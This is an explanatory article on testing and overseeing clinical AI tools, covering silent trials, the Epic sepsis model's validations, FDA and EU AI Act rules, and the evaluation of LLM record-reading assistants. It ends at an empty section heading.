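# Human oversight of clinical AI: testing tools before use and the limits of autonomy in medicine

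## Who checks a medical AI tool, and when

Clinical AI is software, usually built with machine learning, that hospitals and clinics use in the care of patients. It drafts notes, summarises medical records, warns of illness, reads scans and guides surgeons. Human oversight means testing this software before use, checking what it produces and switching it off when it goes wrong, so that it doesn't harm anyone. The amount of oversight varies greatly between tools, and so does the amount the law requires.

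In an imagined hospital, a seventy-year-old woman sees a doctor about a cough, and software called an ambient scribe records the consultation and drafts the clinical note. She gets worse and is soon on a ward, where a program monitors her blood tests and vital signs and alerts the nurses if it calculates a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another program marks a suspicious spot on her chest scan. A surgeon later removes part of her lung by teleoperation, moving a robot's instruments from a console, while software draws the likely position of the blood vessels over the camera picture.

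The time and information available for catching a mistake differ from tool to tool. If the scribe writes that a patient takes 50 milligrams of a drug when she said 15, the doctor who heard her has until the end of the day to read the draft and correct it. If he signs without reading, the error gets harder to catch with every week, because the next doctor to open the record never heard the conversation. A false alarm from the sepsis program takes a few minutes of a nurse's time and perhaps leads to a needless course of antibiotics, but a missed case can kill within hours, and nobody notices the missing alert. A radiologist can judge for herself any spot the program marks on a scan, but she will find a tumour it left unmarked only if she reads the whole image as though the program were not there. Otherwise the tumour may surface a year later. If the program used during an operation draws a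 vessel a centimetre from its true place, the surgeon has only a second or two to catch the error, cannot see the real vessel under the tissue, and cannot undo a cut.

Mistakes by medical AI tools differ in how much harm they do, whether they can be undone, how long there is to catch them, and whether a person looking at the output can tell that it is wrong. A mistake can be serious in one of these ways and minor in another. A missed tumour does grave harm, but slowly, while a wrong dose in a note is easy to spot at first and very hard to spot months later. The risks also depend on the task, and the same large language model (an AI system trained on text that produces text) might draft a letter about parking in one department and propose a dose in another. A hospital therefore has to validate each use case, meaning one tool doing one task for one group of patients in one workflow, rather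 than approve the model as a whole.

### Three forms of checking

People in the field often say that a tool has a "human in the loop", which means only that someone must take part in the decision. The term does not specify what that person can still prevent.

Under *review before action*, a clinician approves each output before it affects the patient, as when a doctor signs a drafted note. In principle this is the strictest arrangement, but its value depends on whether the reviewer has time, has something to compare the output with, and is willing to disagree. People tend to accept a machine's output even when their own judgement differs, which is known as automation bias.

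In *review after action*, the tool's output takes effect immediately and a clinician checks it later, either in every case or in a sample. This works when mistakes can be corrected. For example, a clinic could let software send appointment reminders and have a nurse read fifty of them each week. A surgical team can learn from reviewing a cut afterwards, but the review comes too late to help that patient.

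*Escalation* means that the tool handles ordinary cases and passes a case to a clinician when it meets conditions that someone has written in advance. A confident mistake on an ordinary-looking case will not trigger those conditions. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose that every such safeguard should have a defined trigger, a response, an owner and a logged record. In their examples, software blocks a scan-reading tool when the scanner settings fall outside the range on which developers validated it, and restricts a surgical-planning tool when its uncertainty about the outlines of the anatomy passes a fixed threshold. Nobody has yet run their full design, which is for osteoporosis care, so it shows what careful escalation would involve but not how well it works.

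A tool is *autonomous* when its output takes effect without a clinician approving that particular output. Review after action and escalation are therefore both ways of overseeing an autonomous tool. Real tools often mix forms of oversight, as the sepsis alert does. When it fires, a nurse or doctor checks the patient before anyone gives a drug, which is review before action. But clinicians have no output to review when the alert doesn't fire, so this review can catch false alarms but not missed cases, which can be fatal.

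### What each stage of testing can show

Testing usually starts with *past records*. Developers train a model on old cases whose outcomes they know, then test it on cases they held back. A kidney model from Toronto shows both the value and the limits of this method. *The silent trial* (2022) follows the model from development to live patients. It was built for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney from poor drainage. Many of these infants recover without treatment, but some have an obstruction and need surgery. The team trained the model to tell the two groups apart from ultrasound images, using 1,643 kidney observations from 294 children. On a randomly chosen fifth of these observations, the model flagged 92% of the obstructed kidneys (its *sensitivity*) and left 69% of the unobstructed ones unflagged (its *specificity*). Its *AUROC* was 0.90, which means it had a 90% chance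 of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Testing a tool on old records is cheap and puts nobody at risk. But a random fifth of a dataset, held out for testing, shares the patterns of the other four fifths, including those that will not hold next year. The records also determine what counts as a correct answer. The Toronto team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation, so the model learned to predict surgeons' decisions, which closely but not perfectly match whether a kidney is obstructed.

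*Local validation* repeats the test with the patients, data and workflow of the hospital that will use the tool. It can expose differences in patients, scanners or the way staff fill in records. But if the test uses past data, someone has collected and tidied them after the event, whereas a live system gets data late, incomplete and in whatever format the machine produces.

In a *silent trial*, the tool runs on live patient data while its output stays hidden from the treating clinicians, so it cannot affect care. Hospitals have used a widely sold sepsis alert without this step. From August to December 2020, the Toronto clinicians treated children as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions on 523 kidney observations, 136 of which showed obstruction. The AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0% because the model had flagged every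 kidney.

The team first suspected that differences in the patients were the cause, since they were younger than the training group and had obstructions on a different mix of sides. Giving the model age and side as extra inputs raised the AUROC to only 0.51. The main problem was that the training images were processed JPEGs, while the live ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.85. After retraining on both sets of data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.91 in a second silent trial, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. A doctor looking at a single prediction would not have guessed that the file format was the cause.

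A hospital also needs to know a tool's *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, because this is what a clinician wants to know when a flag appears. In the first silent trial, where the model flagged everything, it was 136 out of 523, or 26%. The second trial had 711 observations and 75 obstructed kidneys. At the reported sensitivity and specificity, the repaired model would have flagged about 73 of the 75, along with about 293 healthy kidneys, for a positive predictive value of roughly 20%. More than 99% of the kidneys it did not flag would have been healthy. The repaired model was far better than the broken one, but its positive predictive value was lower because obstruction was less common in the second group (11% against 26%). A vendor's positive predictive value from another hospital is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the condition is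 about equally common in both places.

A silent trial cannot show what clinicians will do with the output, but it does allow alerts to be compared with outcomes they did not influence. Later stages lose this advantage because doctors act on the alerts and can change the outcomes. If they treat a patient early, she may never develop sepsis, and her alert then looks false in the records.

In a *supervised pilot*, a small group of clinicians reviews each of the tool's outputs before acting on it. The hospital learns how long review takes, how often people override the tool and whether they stop reading the alerts. The pilot does not show whether patients do better, because it has no comparison group and the clinicians who volunteer are often the enthusiastic ones. A few hundred cases are also too few to reveal a rare mistake.

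A *randomised trial* assigns the tool at random to some patients, doctors or wards and compares their results with those of the rest. A difference too large to be explained by chance can then be attributed to the tool. Xu and colleagues also mention the stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the tool but the starting dates are staggered. This is practical when a hospital has already decided to adopt the tool. Even a good trial shows only how the tested version performed in the places that took part, and it is seldom large enough to measure harms that affect one patient in ten thousand.

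*Monitoring* continues as long as the tool is in use. It can reveal a slow decline, a group of patients for whom the tool does worse, or a jump in overrides after an update. It depends on someone later finding out the right answer, which for a scan may take years. Xu and colleagues want any change to the model, the prompt or the knowledge base to count as a new version. They also want hospitals to decide beforehand what will trigger recalibration, suspension or retirement. They insist that passing one stage does not justify moving to the next, so a good silent trial is not enough reason by itself to switch the tool on. That seems right, since a silent trial and live use test different things.

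### What a run of clean cases proves

Suppose doctors check 250 drafted notes in the pilot and find no serious error. That result suggests the scribe's serious errors are uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out.

Let *p* be the true share of notes with a serious error. If the notes are independent of each other, the chance that one note is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* notes in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now ask how large *p* could be before such a run became a surprise, and let a surprise be something that happens less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

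*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a tool handles *n* test cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*. For a pilot of 250 notes with no serious errors, the limit is about 1.2%. In a hospital that produces 100,000 notes a year, that result is compatible with nearly 1,200 seriously wrong ones. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, doctors would need to check about 3,000 notes and find no serious errors. A single failure among the 250 would raise the limit from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

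This is the best case, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. The 711 kidney observations in Toronto's second silent trial came from 202 children, many of whom had several ultrasounds, and a model that misjudges a child once is likely to misjudge the same child again. If 250 clean cases are really 50 patients seen five times each, and the tool is either right every time or wrong every time for a given patient, then *n* is 50 and the limit is 5.8%.

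The formula also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. The Toronto team could not have found the problem with PNGs by testing any number of clean JPEGs. Similarly, a pilot in a quiet clinic with English-speaking patients does not establish an upper limit on the error rate in a noisy emergency department with an interpreter in the room.

The limit also depends on the assumption that the reviewers would have noticed a failure. If they catch only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles to 2.4%.

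### Which software the FDA regulates

In the United States, the first legal question is whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it, and the maker must meet the requirements for devices, which for many products include clearance or approval before sale. Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 to exclude certain decision support software. The FDA explains its current reading of the law in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), where it also confirms that software for patients or caregivers stays under its existing device policies. It issued the first version on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 guidance, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA reissued the guidance with a small correction on 29 January, and Innolitics,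 a regulatory consultancy, transcribed that text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

Decision support escapes the definition only if it meets four criteria at once:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or sensor, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis in the record, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
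3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis of a recommendation for herself, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

Three of the tools in the imagined hospital are easy to classify as devices. The program that marks the chest scan is a device because it analyses an image, and so is the software that locates the vessels from images during the operation. The FDA also lists a sepsis alarm among its examples of devices, even if the alarm uses only information from the record, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. In the agency's view, no software for urgent decisions meets the fourth criterion, because a professional in a hurry cannot examine the basis of a recommendation and automation bias grows under time pressure.

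The scribe is harder to classify. The FDA lists patient reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can fall outside its definition of a device, and a draft that only records what the doctor and patient said seems similar. But the FDA also gives the example of software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a patient's cough, which it counts as a device. A single software update that added this feature could therefore make the scribe a device.

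Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

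None of the four criteria measures how much harm a mistake would do. In the FDA's examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient is not a device if it identifies the studies behind the ranking and those that best match the patient, while a program that ranks treatments for depression is a device if it withholds such details. An error in the chemotherapy ranking would probably be worse and harder to undo. The exemption is based on the expectation that a professional with time and information will catch the mistake before acting on it. For exempt software, that review may be the only outside check.

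The guidance contains recommendations about products. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not regulate clinical practice. An American hospital can learn from the guidance whether a tool should have gone through the FDA and what its maker should disclose about training data and validation, but not how to test the tool on its own wards.

### The oversight duty in the European Union

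American law treats a clinician's ability to check the software as a reason to exempt it, whereas the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to provide that ability to buyers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state.

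Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output. Oversight measures must match the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy, which leaves room for review after action or for escalation. The only rule requiring confirmation by two people concerns biometric identification. Some of the measures Article 14 lists also fit surgery badly. Nobody can reverse a cut, and a robot that stops halfway through one may not be in a safe state, so the maker has to work out what stopping safely means.

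Most medical AI will count as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. This covers most diagnostic imaging and decision-support software, but not simple devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, gives AI that controls a surgical robot as an example of a safety component. An AI scribe that is not a medical device would probably not count as high-risk.

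The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules for AI in medical devices now start a year later than before, on 2 August 2028, which is also the date in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The date of 2 December 2027 applies to the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III to the Act. Manufacturers had lobbied for device law alone to govern medical devices, but the Omnibus moved only machinery out of the relevant list. However, the Commission may now switch off requirements that device law already covers, and a wider revision of the device rules is pending.

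A system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy a scan reader in 2027 and use it unchanged for years without Article 14 applying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may matter to publicly run hospitals.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also gives duties to the hospital, as the "deployer" of the system. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents immediately, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. According to the Future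 of Life Institute's *Article 26*, these duties also start in August 2028 for medical devices.

Neither article specifies how many cases a hospital must test, how many minutes a radiologist should have for each scan, or what error rate should end a pilot. Neither requires a silent trial. A hospital that wants one for its sepsis alert has to find the staff and money itself, and it should write down beforehand which result would make it send the software back.

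## A sepsis alert used before hospitals had tested it

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection gets out of control and damages its own organs. Treatment is mostly antibiotics and fluids, but it has to start early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite estimates that sepsis accounts for 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and that mortality is 4% higher for each hour of delay in treatment. Sepsis is hard to notice in time because the first signs can be a fast pulse, a fever and a slightly odd blood result, and many patients on any ward have all of these for some other reason.

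In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to screen patients for signs of sepsis. Every 15 minutes, the model uses data already in each patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each item of data by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Epic set the weights using about 405,000 past encounters and gave every hospital the same ones. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. Hundreds of hospitals switched the model on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them on their own patients.

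### What Michigan found in 2021

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and the patient showed two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. In total, 2,552 stays (7%) met at least one of these definitions.

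The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

At those rates, about 66 patients in 1,000 hospital stays would have sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them and miss 44, a sensitivity of 33%. It would also flag 159 patients who did not have sepsis, giving it a positive predictive value of 12%. Doctors would already have treated most of the 22 in time. Staff would have to respond to 181 flagged patients to find the five or so whose antibiotics were late.

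These figures count a case as caught if the score reached the threshold at any point before sepsis set in, even days before. But a nurse who gets an alert needs to know the patient's risk over the next few hours. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that staff would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

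An Epic spokesperson disputed the study, arguing that Michigan had set the threshold low, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but a low threshold should also catch more cases, and the model still missed two thirds of them. A higher threshold would have missed even more. The AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

Epic also pointed to Prisma Health in South Carolina, where sepsis mortality fell after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues report a 44% drop in the odds of death but see a high risk of bias, because the researchers there compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff start to notice and code milder cases of sepsis, the death rate among coded patients falls even if the alert prevents no deaths.

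### Why the developer's figures looked better

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, explained that his team and Epic disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when clinicians intervened.

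The definition of sepsis can change a model's measured accuracy considerably. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of the model on 198,494 hospital encounters and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for Medicare's quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which researchers use most, and 0.85 under the CDC's definition. A vendor could honestly report any of these three AUROCs.

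An alert is of little use once treatment has begun. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the first version of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Some of the model's inputs also reflected what clinicians already suspected. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. Her judgement raises the score, and the resulting prediction can count as correct without giving her any new information. Dutta and colleagues report that when researchers counted only the predictions made before treatment started, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from chance.

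Finally, hospitals have different patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version, compared across nine hospitals, did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This is likely because very sick patients often have abnormal blood results and vital signs whether or not they have sepsis, which makes sepsis harder for the model to distinguish.

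### The revised model

The 2021 result describes a model that Epic has since replaced. Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. Each hospital can train version 2 on its own records. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

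Wong and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, including Michigan. At each one, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, then counted the false alarms. The numbers per 1,000 encounters below are calculated from their published rates.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms |
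|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 41 | 25 | about 165 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 64 | 39 | about 110 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 35 | 21 | about 60 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 18 | 11 | about 40 |

The new version beat the original at all four sites. On the same patients, the original had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But Michigan would still have about four times as many false alarms per 1,000 encounters as MetroHealth. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

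The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour of care without a blood count, because Version 2 does not give a reliable score in that hour until the count comes back. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the share caught there drops from 60% to about 42%.

### How to run a silent trial

Most of these problems would show up if a hospital ran the model on its own patients with the output hidden. Dutta and colleagues did this with version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, before the health system considered using the model in care.

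The first step is to freeze the model. The team trained it on about 250,000 of the hospital system's own patient encounters from early 2023, then left the version and its settings unchanged from March to August 2024. If the model had been updated in June, the results would have combined the performance of two versions, and the hospitals would have gone on to use the newer, less tested one.

The frozen model must then run on live data, through the connections it would use in service. Staff match each input to a field in the local record and decide how to handle missing values. At Mass General Brigham, for example, a blank entry for oxygen counted as room air. The Toronto kidney model's trouble with image formats emerged at this stage.

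Nobody treating the patients should see the tool's output. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues could not hide it, because its hospitals depended on sepsis alerts for care and could not turn them off. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient may then count as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 was introduced.

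Someone must also establish which patients really had sepsis, without looking at the scores. The most trusted method is to have physicians read the records, but 198,494 encounters are too many for that. Dutta and colleagues instead wrote database queries and checked them against 35 randomly chosen records. By the formula for clean cases given earlier, the true error rate could be as high as 8% even if all 35 agreed. Definitions based on treatment also leave out the patients who most need an alert, those whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated.

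Next the hospital sets the threshold. At a score of 9, the Mass General Brigham model caught 82% of cases with a median warning of 3.4 hours, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It would have flagged 21% of all encounters, or roughly 250 a day across the nine hospitals. Accuracy figures don't measure whether nurses have time to assess that many more patients. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer patients, but no more than half of those flagged had sepsis at any threshold. The hospital shouldежcheck its chosen threshold again on patients from later weeks, since the score that worked best for one group will usually do a little worse for the next.

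The overall result can hide differences between groups of patients. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital might reasonably use the alert in the emergency department but not in intensive care. They found no racial group for which the model clearly did worse, but their "multiracial or other" group had only 36 cases of sepsis, too few to rule out worse performance in that group.

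The hospital should decide what would count as failure before it sees any results. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department alert with two goals set in advance, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of about 7.2%. The team met the second goal but reached a sensitivity of 76%. It had chosen a strict threshold because an earlier alert had produced so many false alarms that clinicians lost interest in it. Accepting 76% may well have been sensible, but because the team had set its goal in advance, it had to explain the shortfall.

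### Why hospitals should repeat the test

A model that passes testing can still perform worse when the patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. The pandemic had filled the wards with patients who had severe infections, and testing the model on patients from 2019 could not have shown how it would perform on them.

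Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that each hospital should validate a model before using it and then again at regular intervals. The usual practice is to test a model once or twice on data from elsewhere and treat a good result as proof that it works in general. They think no model should be able to work in general, because many inputs depend on hospital practices, such as how often nurses measure blood pressure or when doctors order a test, as well as on the patient's body. If a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would ask how that was possible.

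The argument is persuasive for large hospitals but harder to apply to small ones. The two small "critical access" hospitals in the Mass General Brigham trial had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one of them alone would need nearly three years to collect 300 cases, and by then the vendor would probably have changed the model. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar ones nearby. That would make the test less local, but it would still be more informative than a vendor's figures from a university hospital in another state. Youssef and colleagues point out that even a small amount of local data can help adapt a model to a new site.

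### What published silent trials leave out

Hospitals that want to run a silent trial have no agreed method to follow. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by researchers at Adelaide University, searched the literature from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC or positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what had happened to the patients in the clinic, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. This is a serious gap because an AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. The reviewers also found little about the people who would use the tools or be affected by them.

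Including those people need not be difficult. *The silent trial* reports that a team in Toronto found patients did not know enough about how the kidney model would be used in their care, and redesigned the model's display with that in mind.

Several of the reviewers belong to the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group writing guidance for silent trials. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list what the group wants these trials to cover, including accuracy, data security, fairness to local patients, the choice of threshold and whether the tool fits into the hospital's daily work. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

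Cost is one obstacle, since each hospital tends to build its own software for the trial. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe a shared program for pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. They installed it at three institutions, two in New York and one in Munich, to run an AI model called EAGLE. The model examines images of ordinary stained tissue slides from lung cancers and predicts whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. STEP searches the laboratory's system for new cases at set intervals, sends each slide to the model once, retries failed runs and logs everything. A laboratory can therefore see how many eligible cases the system missed and how long the results took. The paper is evidence that such a trial is practical, but it gives no figures for EAGLE's accuracy at the three sites, so readers cannot yet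 judge from it whether the model is good enough to use.

Even after a good silent trial, a hospital doesn't know whether clinicians will act on the alerts. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to an October 2026 comment, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. If a model flagged 82% of sepsis cases and staff acknowledged true and false alerts alike at that rate, only about 11% of the cases would come to a clinician's attention through the alert.

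The comment contrasts this with TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins that nurses and intensive care doctors helped design. In a prospective study at several hospitals, sepsis mortality fell and patients got antibiotics sooner. Involving clinicians may explain part of the difference, but the two systems also differed in their training data and in the support they got from their hospitals. Neither Dutta and colleagues nor the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues measured whether version 2 of Epic's model saves lives, which would take a randomised trial to establish.

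## How a hospital tests and monitors an assistant that reads patient records

A sepsis alert produces a number, which the hospital can later check against whether the patient had sepsis. Software that answers in sentences is harder to test, and it is spreading quickly. Nearly a third of American hospitals have built generative AI into their electronic records, according to research cited in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026).

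With a record reader, a doctor opens a patient's chart and types a request such as "summarize this admission", and a large language model searches the notes, test results and prescriptions and writes an answer. Duke University's health system in North Carolina built a record reader called Scout, which does not diagnose or recommend treatment. It links each claim in its answers to the note or result that supports it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users gave Scout 80,465 tasks in 11 months, nearly all for direct patient care. Stanford's ChatEHR does similar work and had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

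Hospitals should validate one use case at a time, a principle that is hard to apply to these tools. Scout's users wrote 46,485 different requests, far more than Duke could test.

### Why prose is harder to test than a risk score

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from the records of 68 Stanford patients. A language model wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, along with answers based on earlier notes. Physicians reviewed the questions and answers, and the researchers kept 508 of the 675 questions. The researchers then tested nine language models, each with five ways of selecting notes from the record.

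The team measured *recall*, the share of facts in the reference answer that the model's answer also contained, and *precision*, the share of facts in the model's answer that were also in the reference. Precision never rose above 0.63, mostly because the models added true details that the reference answer lacked. When the team checked a sample of answers against the records, 99.2% of the facts matched. Two good doctors would also write different answers, and the team found that marking against a single reference made the models look worse than they were.

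Omissions were a bigger problem. The best combination had a recall of 0.78, so it left out about one of the five facts in a typical reference answer. Scout's links let a doctor check each sentence in an answer, but to find a missing fact she would have to read the chart herself, which is the work the tool was supposed to save her.

The method of selecting notes also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall when it received the most recent notes. When it searched the record step by step, its recall was 0.08 lower. A hospital therefore has to test the model together with the software that selects the notes it reads.

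Stanford also checks what ChatEHR writes in daily use. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, split 719 summaries into single claims and compared each with the patient's record. The average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted it). In an earlier pilot, most errors involved the order of events, numbers such as lab values, who had done what, or the purpose of a care plan.

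These results are worse than those of Cahoon and colleagues. At their rate of 0.8% unfaithful claims, summaries would need nearly 300 claims each to average 2.33 unsupported ones. The tasks, models and methods of checking all differed, so another hospital can't use either figure to predict its own results. The ChatEHR count also excludes omissions, so a summary that left out the patient's cancer could still get a perfect score.

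### Scoring notes against a rubric

Canvas Medical, a San Francisco company that makes an electronic record system, has tried to write down what a good answer should contain. Its tool, Hyperscribe, listens to a visit, reads the chart and turns the conversation into chart entries such as diagnoses, prescriptions and plans. Clinicians use it at practices that run Canvas's record system. Canvas paid for the study describing this work and employs several of its authors, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. A hospital could still test a record reader the same way.

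Canvas collected 823 cases, 736 from real visits and the rest invented to cover situations that were rare in the real ones. Each case contained a transcript, the patient's history and, usually, the note as it stood before the conversation. For each case, two clinicians separately compared three to five notes written by different versions of Hyperscribe, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a *rubric*, a list of requirements for the note, each weighted by importance.

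A language model then marks any new note from 0 to 1 on each item, and the score is the weighted average:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × mark) / (sum of weights)

Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 5 to recording a new dose, 3 to listing the father's depression as family history, and 2 to not repeating what the chart already says. A note that fully meets the first and third items and half meets the second scores (5 + 1.5 + 2) / 10, or 85%. If it left out the dose, it would score 35%. A rubric can therefore penalise omissions, unlike the ChatEHR count. But a note earns points for what it should contain, so an invented allergy lowers the score only if an item covers it.

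Canvas accepted a rubric only if its scores matched the judgement of the clinician who wrote it. The language model scored the best and worst notes three times each, and the lowest score for the best note had to be higher than the highest score for the worst. Clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed and Canvas selected 1,646. A companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), reports a median gap of 83 points between the best and worst notes. That gap is less impressive because Canvas had already thrown out the rubrics that failed to separate those same notes. The test also doesn't show whether a rubric can distinguish a good note from a slightly better one.

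Clinicians often disagreed about that. The companion paper compared how two clinicians' rubrics ranked the same ten notes, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement in the later experiments was 0.38 to 0.43, so the two rubrics put roughly seven out of ten pairs of notes in the same order. Rubrics written by a language model agreed with the clinicians' rubrics slightly better, at 0.42 to 0.46, and cost about 2 cents each instead of $29.50. But by then most notes scored close to 100%, so the rankings depended on small differences, which the researchers say explains part of the result.

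### Comparing versions and listening to users

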